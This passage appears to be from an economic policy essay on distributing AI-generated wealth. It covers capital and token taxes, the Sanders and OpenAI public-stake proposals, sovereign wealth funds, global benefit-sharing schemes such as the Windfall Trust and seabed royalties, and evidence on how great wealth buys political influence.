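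That advice changes if AI systems come to own or absorb most of the economy's resources. The machines' output would then go into building more machines, and a tax on human consumption would miss it. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest version, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. Suppose $100 trillion of AI capital grows to $120 trillion in a year. A 4% tax would give people $4.8 trillion and leave $115.2 trillion to keep growing, while a 50% tax would give them $60 trillion but leave only $60 trillion, less than the original $100 trillion. The best rate rises to about 11% under a different assumption about how people value growth in their consumption. Both results assume that a government could still collect taxes from machines that controlled nearly everything.

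### Which policies would reduce inequality

Three economists compare a longer list of policies in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). In their model, output depends on two inputs that need each other, physical capital and thinking:

output = F(physical capital, G(human thinking, AI))

Physical capital includes robots and computing hardware as well as ordinary machines. People or AI software can do the thinking. The results depend on how well AI can replace people:

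- If AI remains a tool that people must operate, human thinking stays scarce. Inequality rises for a while and then falls back toward its earlier level.
- If AI can do some essential tasks but not others, people move into the remaining tasks, which pay well. The rise in inequality may last longer, but it still fades.
- If AI can do every essential task, wages shrink toward nothing as a share of income, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital.
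- If AI systems also acquire property, they take a growing share of the economy. Inequality among people may even decline, but only because people as a group own less and less of it.

In a final scenario AI systems seize everything, and no policy matters.

Under full automation, AI companies may first earn, through their software, the income that used to go to workers, and then lose most of it to the owners of chips and robots. Software is easy to copy, so thinking becomes abundant and hardware becomes the bottleneck. Growiec and colleagues deliberately make no numerical predictions, but a simple version of their model illustrates the effect. In this example, thinking starts with 60% of income and physical capital with 40%, and the two are poor substitutes (with an elasticity of 0.5). If thinking becomes ten times as plentiful relative to hardware, thinking's share falls to 13%. At a hundred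 times, it falls to 1.5%.

The table gives their long-run results. Each tax pays for an equal basic income, and the effects go in the same direction whether AI automates some or all tasks.

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing hardware | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
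| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Consumption tax | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI services, such as a token tax | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A token tax does worst because its base disappears. It could reduce inequality in the short run, perhaps by more than a capital tax would, since AI companies have very few owners. A capital tax keeps working. Under full automation, if no capital belongs to foreigners or AI systems, a tax at rate t that pays for equal transfers has this effect:

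variance of income = (1 − t)² × variance before the tax

A 50% tax would halve the gap between any two people's incomes and reduce the variance, a measure of how spread out incomes are, to a quarter of its previous level. A basic income without such a tax would leave the dollar gaps unchanged, and if it didn't rise with capital income, it would soon be small by comparison.

Larsen and colleagues propose that governments cap the number of robots and computers, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would have to pay before building anything, which would make evasion harder.

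Growiec and colleagues favor both universal basic capital and a basic income funded by capital taxes. They expect universal basic capital to last longer politically, because owners who are taxed keep their capital and have a reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. They add that citizens must not be able to sell their holdings or accumulate more, or ownership would become concentrated again.

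If this model is right, a public fund that owned only AI developers might hold the wrong shares, since the income would move to whoever owned the hardware. But the model barely covers monopoly, and a company with a lasting lead could keep the price of its AI high.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026, President Trump supported the idea of making the public a partner in the leading AI companies, telling reporters "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Soon afterward, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a far larger public stake than any the AI companies have offered.

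Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to the Associated Press story *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (Cappelletti, 2026). The shares would go into a public wealth fund worth nearly $7 trillion under an independent commission. The bill would cover AI companies with yearly revenue of at least $200 million and give the government equal representation on their boards, with the power to block decisions that harm the public, according to 杨's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金*. The fund would pay dividends and finance housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

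The first dividend would be 5% of the fund, or about $1,000 per person, according to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026). The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion divided among 340 million people is $1,029. But a $7 trillion fund implies companies worth $14 trillion. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are together worth about a third of that, so most of the fund would have to come from large, older companies such as Alphabet. Anthropic also pays no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares each year or use its board seats to change that policy.

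Many savers would gain more than they lost. If the companies make up $14 trillion of a $70 trillion stock market, someone with $50,000 in an index fund has $10,000 invested in them and would lose $5,000. An equal share of the new fund would be worth about $20,600. Only people with more than about $206,000 in stock would lose more than they gained, though that threshold would be lower if the tax also reduced share prices.

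A tax on shares that already exist cannot discourage the investment that created them, but it would probably discourage new investment, because investors might expect Congress to impose such a tax again. Partly for this reason, Korinek and Lockwood do not treat one-time taxes on existing capital as a practical policy. Sanders's tax, which Congress has not passed, would also face a challenge in court. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. When the Supreme Court upheld a tax on foreign earnings in 2024, it left open whether that rule covers taxes on wealth.

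OpenAI's own proposal is a tenth as large. In early July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described preliminary talks on a public ownership deal, which Sam Altman considers the best way to share the gains from AI. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the company had been talking with White House officials for more than a year about donating between 1% and 5% of its equity. Other AI companies would contribute similar stakes to a fund modeled on Alaska's.

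A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation (The American Bazaar, *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO*, 2026). That is about $125 for each American, and paying out 5% of the stake's value each year would give each person about $6. If OpenAI reached the $25 trillion valuation that windfall profits might imply, the same payout rate would give each person about $184 a year. OpenAI's existing owners would bear the cost. If OpenAI issued new shares, about $11 billion of it would fall on the OpenAI Foundation, so part of the gift would move money from a charity to the government.

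The talks had produced no formal agreement by July 2, and The American Bazaar expected any deal to need approval from Congress. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would join.

### What voters did in November 2026

California's Proposition 40 asked voters to approve a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for health care. The health workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion. An Anthropic founder with $23 billion would have owed about $1.1 billion.

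Voters rejected the measure by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. The union plans to try again in 2028, but it would have to persuade voters to reverse the ban because legislators cannot override it (*A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, ABC News, 2026).

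The defeat counts against the view that voters will claim AI wealth when they get the chance, though opponents far outspent supporters on the campaign. But the same voters indefinitely extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000. Washington's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado's adopted higher rates for higher incomes. People seem more willing to tax large incomes than large fortunes. This matters for AI wealth because income taxes don't cover gains on shares that founders haven't sold.

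### Alaska, Norway and Malaysia

Alaska changed its constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, starting with $1,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments didn't reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time.

The dividend is less secure than the fund. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that residents had no automatic right to a dividend, because legislators must approve the spending each year. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982 but worth much less, and far below what the old formula would have paid. This supports Trammell and Ho's concern about cash that depends on the state's continued goodwill,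 although Alaskans have defended the dividend well enough to keep it.

Norway puts its government's oil revenue into a fund worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per person, and spends the returns mostly on public services. Since 2017, governments have aimed to spend no more than 3% of the fund a year on average, which is the fund's expected return after inflation, though they can spend more in a crisis, as they did during the pandemic. The central bank manages the fund, and parliament and the finance ministry set its rules. The fund invests only outside Norway, so politicians cannot use it to support local companies. It may own at most 10% of the voting shares in a listed company.

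Norway already had honest courts and a stable democracy when it found oil, so the rules explain only part of its fund's success. The funds that Sanders and OpenAI propose would also be much riskier at first than Norway's, because they would own shares in a single industry, while Norway's owns small stakes in thousands of companies.

Malaysia's government set up 1MDB, another state investment fund, in 2009. Prime Minister Najib Razak chaired its board of advisers, and its constitution required his written consent for major decisions. The fund had little income of its own and borrowed billions of dollars. According to the US Justice Department, officials and their associates stole about $4.5 billion between 2009 and 2015. Some of the money paid for a yacht and paintings, and hundreds of millions of dollars went into Najib's personal bank accounts. Najib replaced the attorney general who was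 investigating in 2015.

Voters did hold Najib responsible, but only in 2018, and courts convicted him after he lost power. The case suggests that the head of government should neither control a fund's investments nor choose its auditors. The independent commission in Sanders's bill would meet the first condition only if a president couldn't control it. In 2025 President Trump fired members of several US commissions that Congress had designed to be independent.

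### A government that owns what it regulates

A government with shares in AI companies would earn more if it regulated them less strictly. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want this conflict, because a public stake would insure Anthropic and OpenAI against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

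Norway provides some evidence that even small stakes in companies can influence a government's policy. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the ethical rules for excluding companies from its sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed the rules. The government feared that they could force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

Defenders of public ownership can point out that the US Treasury already gains from lax regulation without owning any shares, because it taxes corporate profits. But the Treasury taxes every company at the same rate, whereas a fund that owned 5% of OpenAI and nothing of its newer rivals would benefit if the government protected OpenAI from them. Contributions from all AI companies above a certain size would reduce this problem, as would keeping the fund's managers separate from the regulators.

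A government that owns shares in a company must also decide how to vote them. The US government agreed to vote its 2025 stake in Intel, about 10% of the chipmaker, with the company's board on most matters. This limits political interference, but it also gives up the control that led Trammell and Ho to rank public wealth funds above basic income. Sanders's plan would give the government that control, but officials on an AI company's board would then share responsibility for products that the government's own regulators might later want to ban.

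### Companies that leave and citizens elsewhere

Opponents of Proposition 40, California's wealth tax, warned that billionaires would leave the state and stop paying its income tax. The measure would have applied to anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, so moving after that date wouldn't have avoided the tax. But a billionaire who expected another wealth tax proposal in 2028 would still have had a reason to leave.

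Companies can move too, or shift their profits on paper. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main rules. Governments can instead tax sales to local customers, which a company cannot move without losing those customers. Growiec and colleagues mention a similar proposal, which would base companies' contributions to a universal basic capital fund on their domestic sales. Governments can also tax land and power supplies, which stay where they are, and data centers, which are expensive to abandon. A government that already owns shares keeps its claim on dividends wherever the company goes, which is one of the better arguments for taking a stake early.

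These measures would help the US more than countries without a leading AI company. Those countries can tax what their residents spend on AI, but not the profits or shares of a company based in California. If they have the money, they could also buy shares, as Norway does. The Sanders and OpenAI proposals would pay only Americans, even though workers in other countries could also lose income to AI.

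## The case for treating humanity as the beneficiary

A national fund would do nothing for a call-center worker in Manila who lost a job to an American company's AI. Some people therefore argue that the gains from AI belong to everyone, wherever they live. Their main reasons are that AI companies trained their models on knowledge that billions of people produced, and that everyone bears the risk if the technology goes wrong.

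### Shared knowledge and shared risk

Anna Yelizarova, who helped found the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on sharing AI wealth, argues in *The Missing Institution* that a payment to every person would recognize a legitimate claim and not be charity. Yelizarova also suggests a trade in which the rest of society would grant AI labs the broad copyright exemptions they want in return for a living income. A blog post by the campaign group Equal Right, *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, compares training AI on human writing to extracting oil from land where a community has always lived.

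The comparison with oil is weak because burning oil uses it up, while training on Wikipedia leaves it intact. Every industry also uses knowledge it didn't create, and drug companies don't owe anyone a dividend for using the germ theory of disease. The argument is stronger when an AI model takes work away from the people who wrote its training data. But the law compensates those people individually, if at all. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

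Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that if a few people expose everyone to a danger, everyone should share the benefits when things go well. A dividend can't compensate the victims of a disaster, though, since there would be no profits to divide. The risk may therefore be a better reason to give people a say in what AI companies do than to send them money afterward.

Shared human knowledge is the most common reason people give for sharing AI's benefits, according to an international survey. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries with the Windfall Trust for *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Shared knowledge was the main reason for 46% of respondents, and compensation for lost jobs was the main reason for 32%. Only 13% thought companies owed people for using their personal data. In the Middle East and North Africa, however, compensation for lost jobs was well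 ahead, at 50%.

### Money, a say and ownership

Supporters of this view often fail to distinguish three claims: that everyone should receive money, have a say in how it is spent, and own the asset that earns it. Existing arrangements show that people can easily have one of these things without the others.

- Alaskans receive money from their state's oil fund, but they don't own shares in it, and legislators can cut the payment.
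- Members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians have a firmer claim. According to Yelizarova, they receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, tribal law protects the payments, and a trust holds children's shares until they grow up.
- Savers in an index fund own part of many companies, but fund managers usually cast the votes.
- Humanity legally owns the minerals of the deep seabed and has not received any royalties from them.

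A global scheme could achieve the first of these aims but fail at the others. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that money gives recipients the most flexibility but may not satisfy countries that want to take part in developing AI and determine their own future.

### What an equal payment would be worth

Suppose one company earns 1% of gross world product and gives 20% of that profit to humanity in equal payments.

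1. At 2026 levels of output, the profit is $1,263 billion.
2. A fifth of that is $252.6 billion.
3. Divided among eight billion people, it comes to about $32 each per year.

Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund* puts average annual income between 2015 and 2019 at $925 in Nepal and $47,639 in Germany. The payment would equal about 12 days' income for the average Nepali and six hours' income for the average German. Incomes in both countries have risen since, so it would cover slightly less time today.

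Even this assumes an unusually generous company. Under the example schedule in the Windfall Clause, a company with the same profit would owe only enough to pay each person $1.42. Paying everyone $3 a day would take gifts from about 35 companies, which together would have to earn 35% of the world's output.

The money would go further if it went to the poorest people first. Divided among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, it would give each about $316, or at least three months' income. Most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey preferred something like this to equal shares. If a fund had a limited budget, 55% would give more to fewer people in real need, and 64% would begin in the poorest regions even if AI had not caused the poverty there.

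Somebody would also have to find the recipients. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and many of them are among the poorest.

### The Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust has the same name and much the same original purpose as one of the distributors that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, began turning the first design into a separate organization in late 2024. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes that design as a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with everyone born entitled to a share. The fund would pay income to the most vulnerable people first and gradually build up a minimum income for everyone.

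If everyone born is a beneficiary, the trustees could not drop a country that offended them, and newborns would join automatically. However, a trust must be set up under some country's law, and none has a standard form for a trust with eight billion beneficiaries. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, an early project summary, lists several possible legal forms, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Singapore company limited by guarantee and a waqf, the perpetual endowment of Islamic law. The project's organizers expected a prototype to take a year and cost about $100,000, with lawyers working for free, and a more sophisticated version to take over five years.

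Yelizarova would no longer rely on companies' voluntary promises to share profits, which they can evade. Each of the essay's alternatives needs cooperation from someone with a reason to refuse: acquiring shares in AI companies early, charging large firms that replace many of their workers with AI, or persuading governments to pass on part of their tax revenue.

Equal Right suggests a global fund with several sources of money, including a levy of 10% to 15% on AI companies' revenue above $1 billion. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, a 15% levy would raise about $10 billion a year from that company. That is only about $1.25 per person worldwide, but slightly more than Anthropic's adjusted operating profit at the same pace.

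More recently, the Windfall Trust has worked mainly on government policy. It published a collection of policy proposals meant to help individual countries prepare, according to its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*. In August 2026 it was one of 14 projects that shared $1 million from OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The Trust is using its grant for working groups in the US, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, plus one on international coordination, all due to report in 2027. The shift to policy is probably realistic, since the Trust can't levy taxes as governments can, but it also moves the work away from a fund that humanity would own.

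### Asking people, and choosing some by lot

The Collective Intelligence Project's survey is one of the few to ask people across the world how they would run such a fund. Participants gave their own reasons and voted on one another's. For a new fund, 52% preferred a small team of experts. For a fund that had reached global scale, 69% wanted a large representative council, but more of them would choose its members for expertise (48%) than by election (34%) or government appointment (11%).

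Their answers about cash seem to conflict. If AI automated many local jobs, 57% would want free public services for their community and only 10% would want cash. But 67% thought a global fund should send cash directly to people. The researchers suspect that people want services but don't trust governments to provide them, and 56% did distrust their own government. The two questions also differ, since somebody might reasonably want a local hospital and still doubt that a global fund could run one.

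The survey was online, so it provides little evidence about people without reliable internet access, who are among those a global fund would most need to reach. Most participants (67%) were under 35, and none had real money to divide.

A citizens' assembly can give people more time and real authority. Organizers invite a large random sample of people, then select members who match the population by age, sex, education and other traits. The members hear from experts, discuss the question over several weekends and vote. In 2024 the Austrian heir Marlene Engelhorn let 50 residents decide how to use €25 million of inherited wealth. The organizers had invited 10,000 people at random. The members met over six weekends and agreed to divide the money among 77 organizations.

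A worldwide assembly is possible too. In 2021 the Global Assembly used a lottery weighted by population to choose 100 people, who discussed climate change online before that year's United Nations summit. Such a lottery would give India and China about 17 seats each on average, and the United States about four. But the Global Assembly had no power over the summit, and nobody has given a similar group control of a large sum.

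*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are good at developing norms about safety and responsibility but badly suited to diagnosing technical failures. Decisions about money should be divided in a similar way. Fifty ordinary people can judge as well as any banker whether the poorest should come first, but they would need professionals to invest the fund.

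### What common ownership of the seabed has paid

The closest precedent for humanity as an owner is the deep seabed. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that countries develop its minerals for everyone's benefit, with particular attention to poor countries. Under the 1982 Law of the Sea treaty, all rights in the minerals beyond national waters are "vested in mankind as a whole." The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, acts on humanity's behalf. Cooper, a consultant who advised the Authority in 2026, describes how the money would flow:

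1. A mining company would pay the Authority a royalty, probably 2.5% at first and 7.5% after five years of production.
2. The Authority would subtract its own running costs, then set aside compensation for developing countries whose mines on land had lost business.
3. It could share what was left, through payments to governments, grants from a proposed Common Heritage Fund, or both.

The International Seabed Authority has had no royalties to share so far. Companies have only explored the seabed, and no commercial mining contract is in force (Bombaka and Tippet, *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, 2026). In July 2026 the Authority's council again failed to finish the rules for mining (Mongabay, *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract*, 2026). The Authority depends on members' dues instead. Its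 *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) lists 49 member states that were at least two years behind on payments, including six that had never paid.

Future payments from seabed mining would be modest. Bombaka and Tippet estimate that with six mines, the average African country would receive $344,000 a year at first and about $3.4 million a year after 2035. Mining companies would receive 94% to 98% of the revenue, before mining costs. Greenpeace, which wants a moratorium on seabed mining, commissioned the analysis. But Cooper also expects the payments to be too small to make much difference to most developing countries, which is why the report favors pooling the money in a fund.

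The Authority's leading formula for direct payments is more useful as a model for AI. A country's share rises with its population and falls with its average income, subject to a minimum and a maximum. If the Authority had $250 million to distribute, Nepal would get about 12 cents per person and Germany about a quarter of a cent. With the $252.6 billion from the AI company, the same formula would give each Nepali about $120 and each German about $2.40.

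Deep-sea mining is difficult, and 46 countries want to ban or pause it for environmental reasons, so it would be unfair to blame common ownership for the lack of payments. The behavior of powerful countries is a better guide to what might happen with AI. Industrial countries objected to the original terms, and a 1994 agreement softened them, for example by freeing governments from any duty to finance the Authority's own mining company. Even so, the US has never joined the treaty. The Metals Company, whose subsidiary explores under a contract with the Authority, has applied for American permits to mine the same areas.

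The seabed was also an easier case than AI. It lies outside every country, and nobody was earning money from it in 1967. AI companies already have shareholders, and their governments can tax and regulate them. The 1979 Moon Agreement declared the Moon's resources a common heritage too, but fewer than 20 countries have ratified it, none of them a leading space power.

### Who would speak for humanity

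The United Nations represents governments, some of them unelected. Its General Assembly gives each country one vote, so the 97 least populous members could form a majority with less than 5% of the world's people. Allocating votes by population would give India and China together more than a third of them. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mostly on economic size, and the US has about 16.5% of them, enough to block decisions that require an 85% majority.

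The Seabed Authority combines several of these principles. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), every member belongs to its assembly, but the 36 seats on its council are divided among large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, large exporters, developing countries with special interests, and the world's regions. An AI council modeled on this one would reserve seats for the countries that build AI. That might persuade them to join, but it would give some of the strongest votes to the countries that need the wealth least.

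A trust with fixed beneficiaries avoids part of this problem, because trustees who must pay everybody equally have little to vote on. They would still have to decide when to sell shares, how much to pay out and how to vote the fund's stock.

### Blocked payments and early mistakes

The government of the country where an AI company is based could block or tax payments abroad. By default, the US already withholds 30% of the dividends its companies pay to foreigners. Sanctions also prevent American companies from sending money to North Koreans without a license, so a payment to everyone in the world would need the Treasury's permission. Moving the trust to Switzerland wouldn't help much, since the company would remain under American law.

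Yelizarova replies that a crisis can change what governments will accept. In 1944, after a depression and during a world war, 44 countries met at Bretton Woods and planned the IMF and the World Bank. This example supports having a plan ready, but the countries that put in the most money also got the most votes in both institutions, so a crisis might produce a global fund without an equal say in it.

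Deciding early who will benefit also has risks. If a company had promised in 1990 to divide its future profits among everyone then alive, more than half of today's population would get nothing. A promise to pay governments could enrich a dictator who took power later. One answer is to fix the principle and review the details. Cooper recommends this for the seabed fund, with a compulsory review of its formula and governance every five years. The treaty likewise bars amendments to the basic principle of common heritage, but the 1994 agreement still changed the commercial terms to satisfy the countries best able to mine.

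### Who controls the money in the meantime

Suppose an AI company's directors sincerely want to give humanity a fifth of the profit. They need an organization that can accept the money, a rule for dividing it and a way to pay people. Until these exist, the money stays in an account the company controls. The directors choose how to invest it, whether to spend some in the meantime, and whom to hire to design the permanent organization. Humanity can't sue to make them act faster, and the sum they control grows with each year of delay.

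This can happen even when the owner wants to give up control. Engelhorn let an assembly of strangers decide where the €25 million went, but set the conditions beforehand and would have got the money back if the assembly had failed to agree. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund starts from a similar position, because the company owns it and has promised to settle its governance later.

Time may also be short. Anthropic would reach the windfall threshold in a little over three years if its profit grew as fast as its revenue has recently, but the Windfall Trust's planners thought a full version of the trust would take more than five years to build.

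## How far great wealth buys political influence

An AI company's owners could spend part of their profits on shaping the laws that determine how much they keep. They could pay for election campaigns and lobbyists, buy news companies and social networks, fund research that judges and politicians rely on, or run for office themselves. A company can also gain influence without spending anything on politics if the government comes to depend on its products.

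The evidence is much better for some of these channels than for others. Campaign donations get the most attention, partly because US law requires committees to disclose most of them, but they are probably one of the less reliable ways to change a law.

### Whose views US policy follows

The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They compared these outcomes with the views of people in the middle of the income distribution, people at its 90th percentile and major interest groups.

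In a single statistical model, Gilens and Page found a coefficient of 0.76 for affluent people's support, 0.56 for interest groups' support, and 0.03 for middle-income people's support, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people favored and about 45% of those that four in five favored. Many news outlets reported the study as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

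Critics pointed out that the two income groups usually wanted the same thing. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, affluent people got their way about 98 times (53%) and middle-income people about 87 times (47%). If coin tosses had decided those 185 proposals, the affluent would have done at least that well nearly a quarter of the time. Omar Bashir, another critic, used simulations to show that the original model could badly underestimate the middle group's influence because the two groups' views were so similar.

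Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have "democracy by coincidence." This is a fair point, and it matters for AI wealth because richer people and other citizens are least likely to agree about taxing the rich. But the critics are right that the data cannot show that middle-income Americans are powerless.

Neither side was studying billionaires. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 a year. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed a richer group, 83 people around Chicago with a median wealth of $7.5 million. Only 35% of them thought the federal government should spend whatever was necessary on good public schools, compared with 87% of the general public. About half had contacted a congressional office in the previous six months. So the very rich do want different policies from the general public and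 have unusual access, but we can't tell from a survey of 83 people in one city how often they get the policies they want.

Campaign donations are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer studied about 750 German policy proposals from 1980 to 2013 and found that policy there also followed the views of better-off citizens more closely than those of poorer citizens, even though German parties get much of their money from the state. Politicians who are well-off and mostly know other well-off people may favor the policies those people want without anybody paying them.

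### Campaign money and election results

Candidates who spend more usually win, but donors also prefer to give to likely winners. To separate these effects, the economist Steven Levitt in 1994 studied US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Their personal appeal stayed roughly constant between races while their spending changed. An extra $100,000, or around $250,000 in today's money, added less than a third of a percentage point to a candidate's vote share.

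Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached a similar conclusion from 49 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect of mail, phone calls and canvassing in general elections was zero. Most voters already knew which party they preferred. The effects were larger in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, and in votes on ballot measures, which carry no party labels.

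Changes in campaign finance law provide another test. Until the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, about half the states banned companies and unions from spending independently on state elections. Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared these states with the rest and estimated that ending the bans raised Republican candidates' chance of winning a state house seat by about four percentage points. The decision also led to super PACs, political committees that may raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate their spending with a candidate.

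Very wealthy donors should therefore get the most influence from spending on primaries, little-known local races and ballot measures. Billionaires spent $378 million against California's wealth tax ballot measure and won by less than six points.

### Lobbying and access

Donations also buy access to politicians. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that the attendees were donors as when it called them only local constituents.

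It is harder to show that meetings change laws. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington and found almost no link between how much money each side had and which side won (*Lobbying and Policy Change*, 2009). Most often, policy stayed the same. They suspected that wealthy interests had already won in earlier years, so existing law reflected their influence. If that is right, AI shareholders start with an advantage, because no special tax on windfall profits exists and they only have to prevent one.

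Lobbying can be very profitable even when its effect is small. Karam Kang studied lobbying on energy bills in the 2007–2008 Congress and estimated that it barely changed a bill's chance of passing. Yet companies earned an average return of more than 130% on their spending, because the bills were worth so much to them. In an extreme case, 93 companies spent $283 million lobbying for a 2004 tax break on foreign profits and saved $62.5 billion, about $220 for every dollar spent. That ratio overstates what their lobbying achieved, since other companies wanted the tax break too and Congress might have passed it anyway.

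### Media, ideas and public office

Owning a news company can change votes by a modest amount. Fox News reached some American towns years before others, for reasons that had little to do with the towns' politics. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared these towns and found that the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. A shift of that size wouldn't change the result of most elections, but it was enough to decide Florida in 2000.

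Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain found that after the Sinclair group bought a set of local television stations in 2017, those stations covered more national politics and moved to the right compared with other stations in the same areas. Musk bought Twitter, now X, for $44 billion in 2022. In a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 users, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that using X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks, instead of a chronological one, made people's political views somewhat more conservative. The experiment does not show that Musk intended this effect.

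Philanthropy can reach people whom campaign advertisements would not persuade. By 1990, nearly half of US federal judges had taken a two-week economics course that companies and conservative foundations helped fund. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu found that, after attending, judges decided more economic cases in a conservative direction and ruled against regulators more often. A course for judges is neither lobbying nor a political donation, so Anthropic's promise about its fund's shares would not rule out paying for one.

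Some billionaires take political office themselves. Daniel Krcmaric, Stephen Nelson and Andrew Roberts traced the careers of more than 2,000 billionaires and found that over 11% had held or sought office, much more often in autocracies than in democracies. Holding office can also help a politician's business. David Szakonyi compared Russian companies whose bosses narrowly won seats in regional legislatures with those whose bosses narrowly lost, and estimated that winning raised a company's revenue by about 60%. Courts and newspapers in a stronger democracy would probably limit such gains, though nobody has measured by how much.

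### When a government needs the company

SpaceX has more influence over the US government than its donations alone could buy, because its Dragon capsule has for years been the main American way to get astronauts into orbit. During an argument with President Trump in June 2025, Musk announced that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, but he withdrew the threat within hours. In 2022, he refused a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, a military decision that a government would normally make.

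AI could create the same kind of dependence if armies, tax offices and hospitals came to run on one company's models. But governments can fight back. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He could do that partly because rival models were available, so a company with a lasting lead would be much harder to punish.

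### Elon Musk as donor and official

Musk has used nearly all of these channels, so his record is the best guide to what the largest fortunes can now buy. He spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump, and some of it paid for a daily $1 million giveaway to registered voters in swing states. Trump won all seven swing states, but he gained fewer points there since 2020 than he did nationally, which suggests the money was not decisive. Democrats also spent heavily there, so the effects of the two campaigns may have largely cancelled each other out.

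After the donations, Musk directed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in practice from January to May 2025, though he was only a temporary official. Its staff cancelled contracts, pushed out thousands of federal workers and helped close the US Agency for International Development. *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that DOGE also gained illegal access to sensitive data. Musk was not elected to the job, and he very likely would not have had it without his donations and his ownership of X.

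Musk got much less from Congress. In July 2025 it passed a budget law he had campaigned against, which ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars, including Teslas. Total federal spending rose that year despite DOGE. In an April 2025 election for Wisconsin's supreme court, Musk and his groups spent more than $20 million on a candidate who lost by ten points. In May he said he would do "a lot less" political spending.

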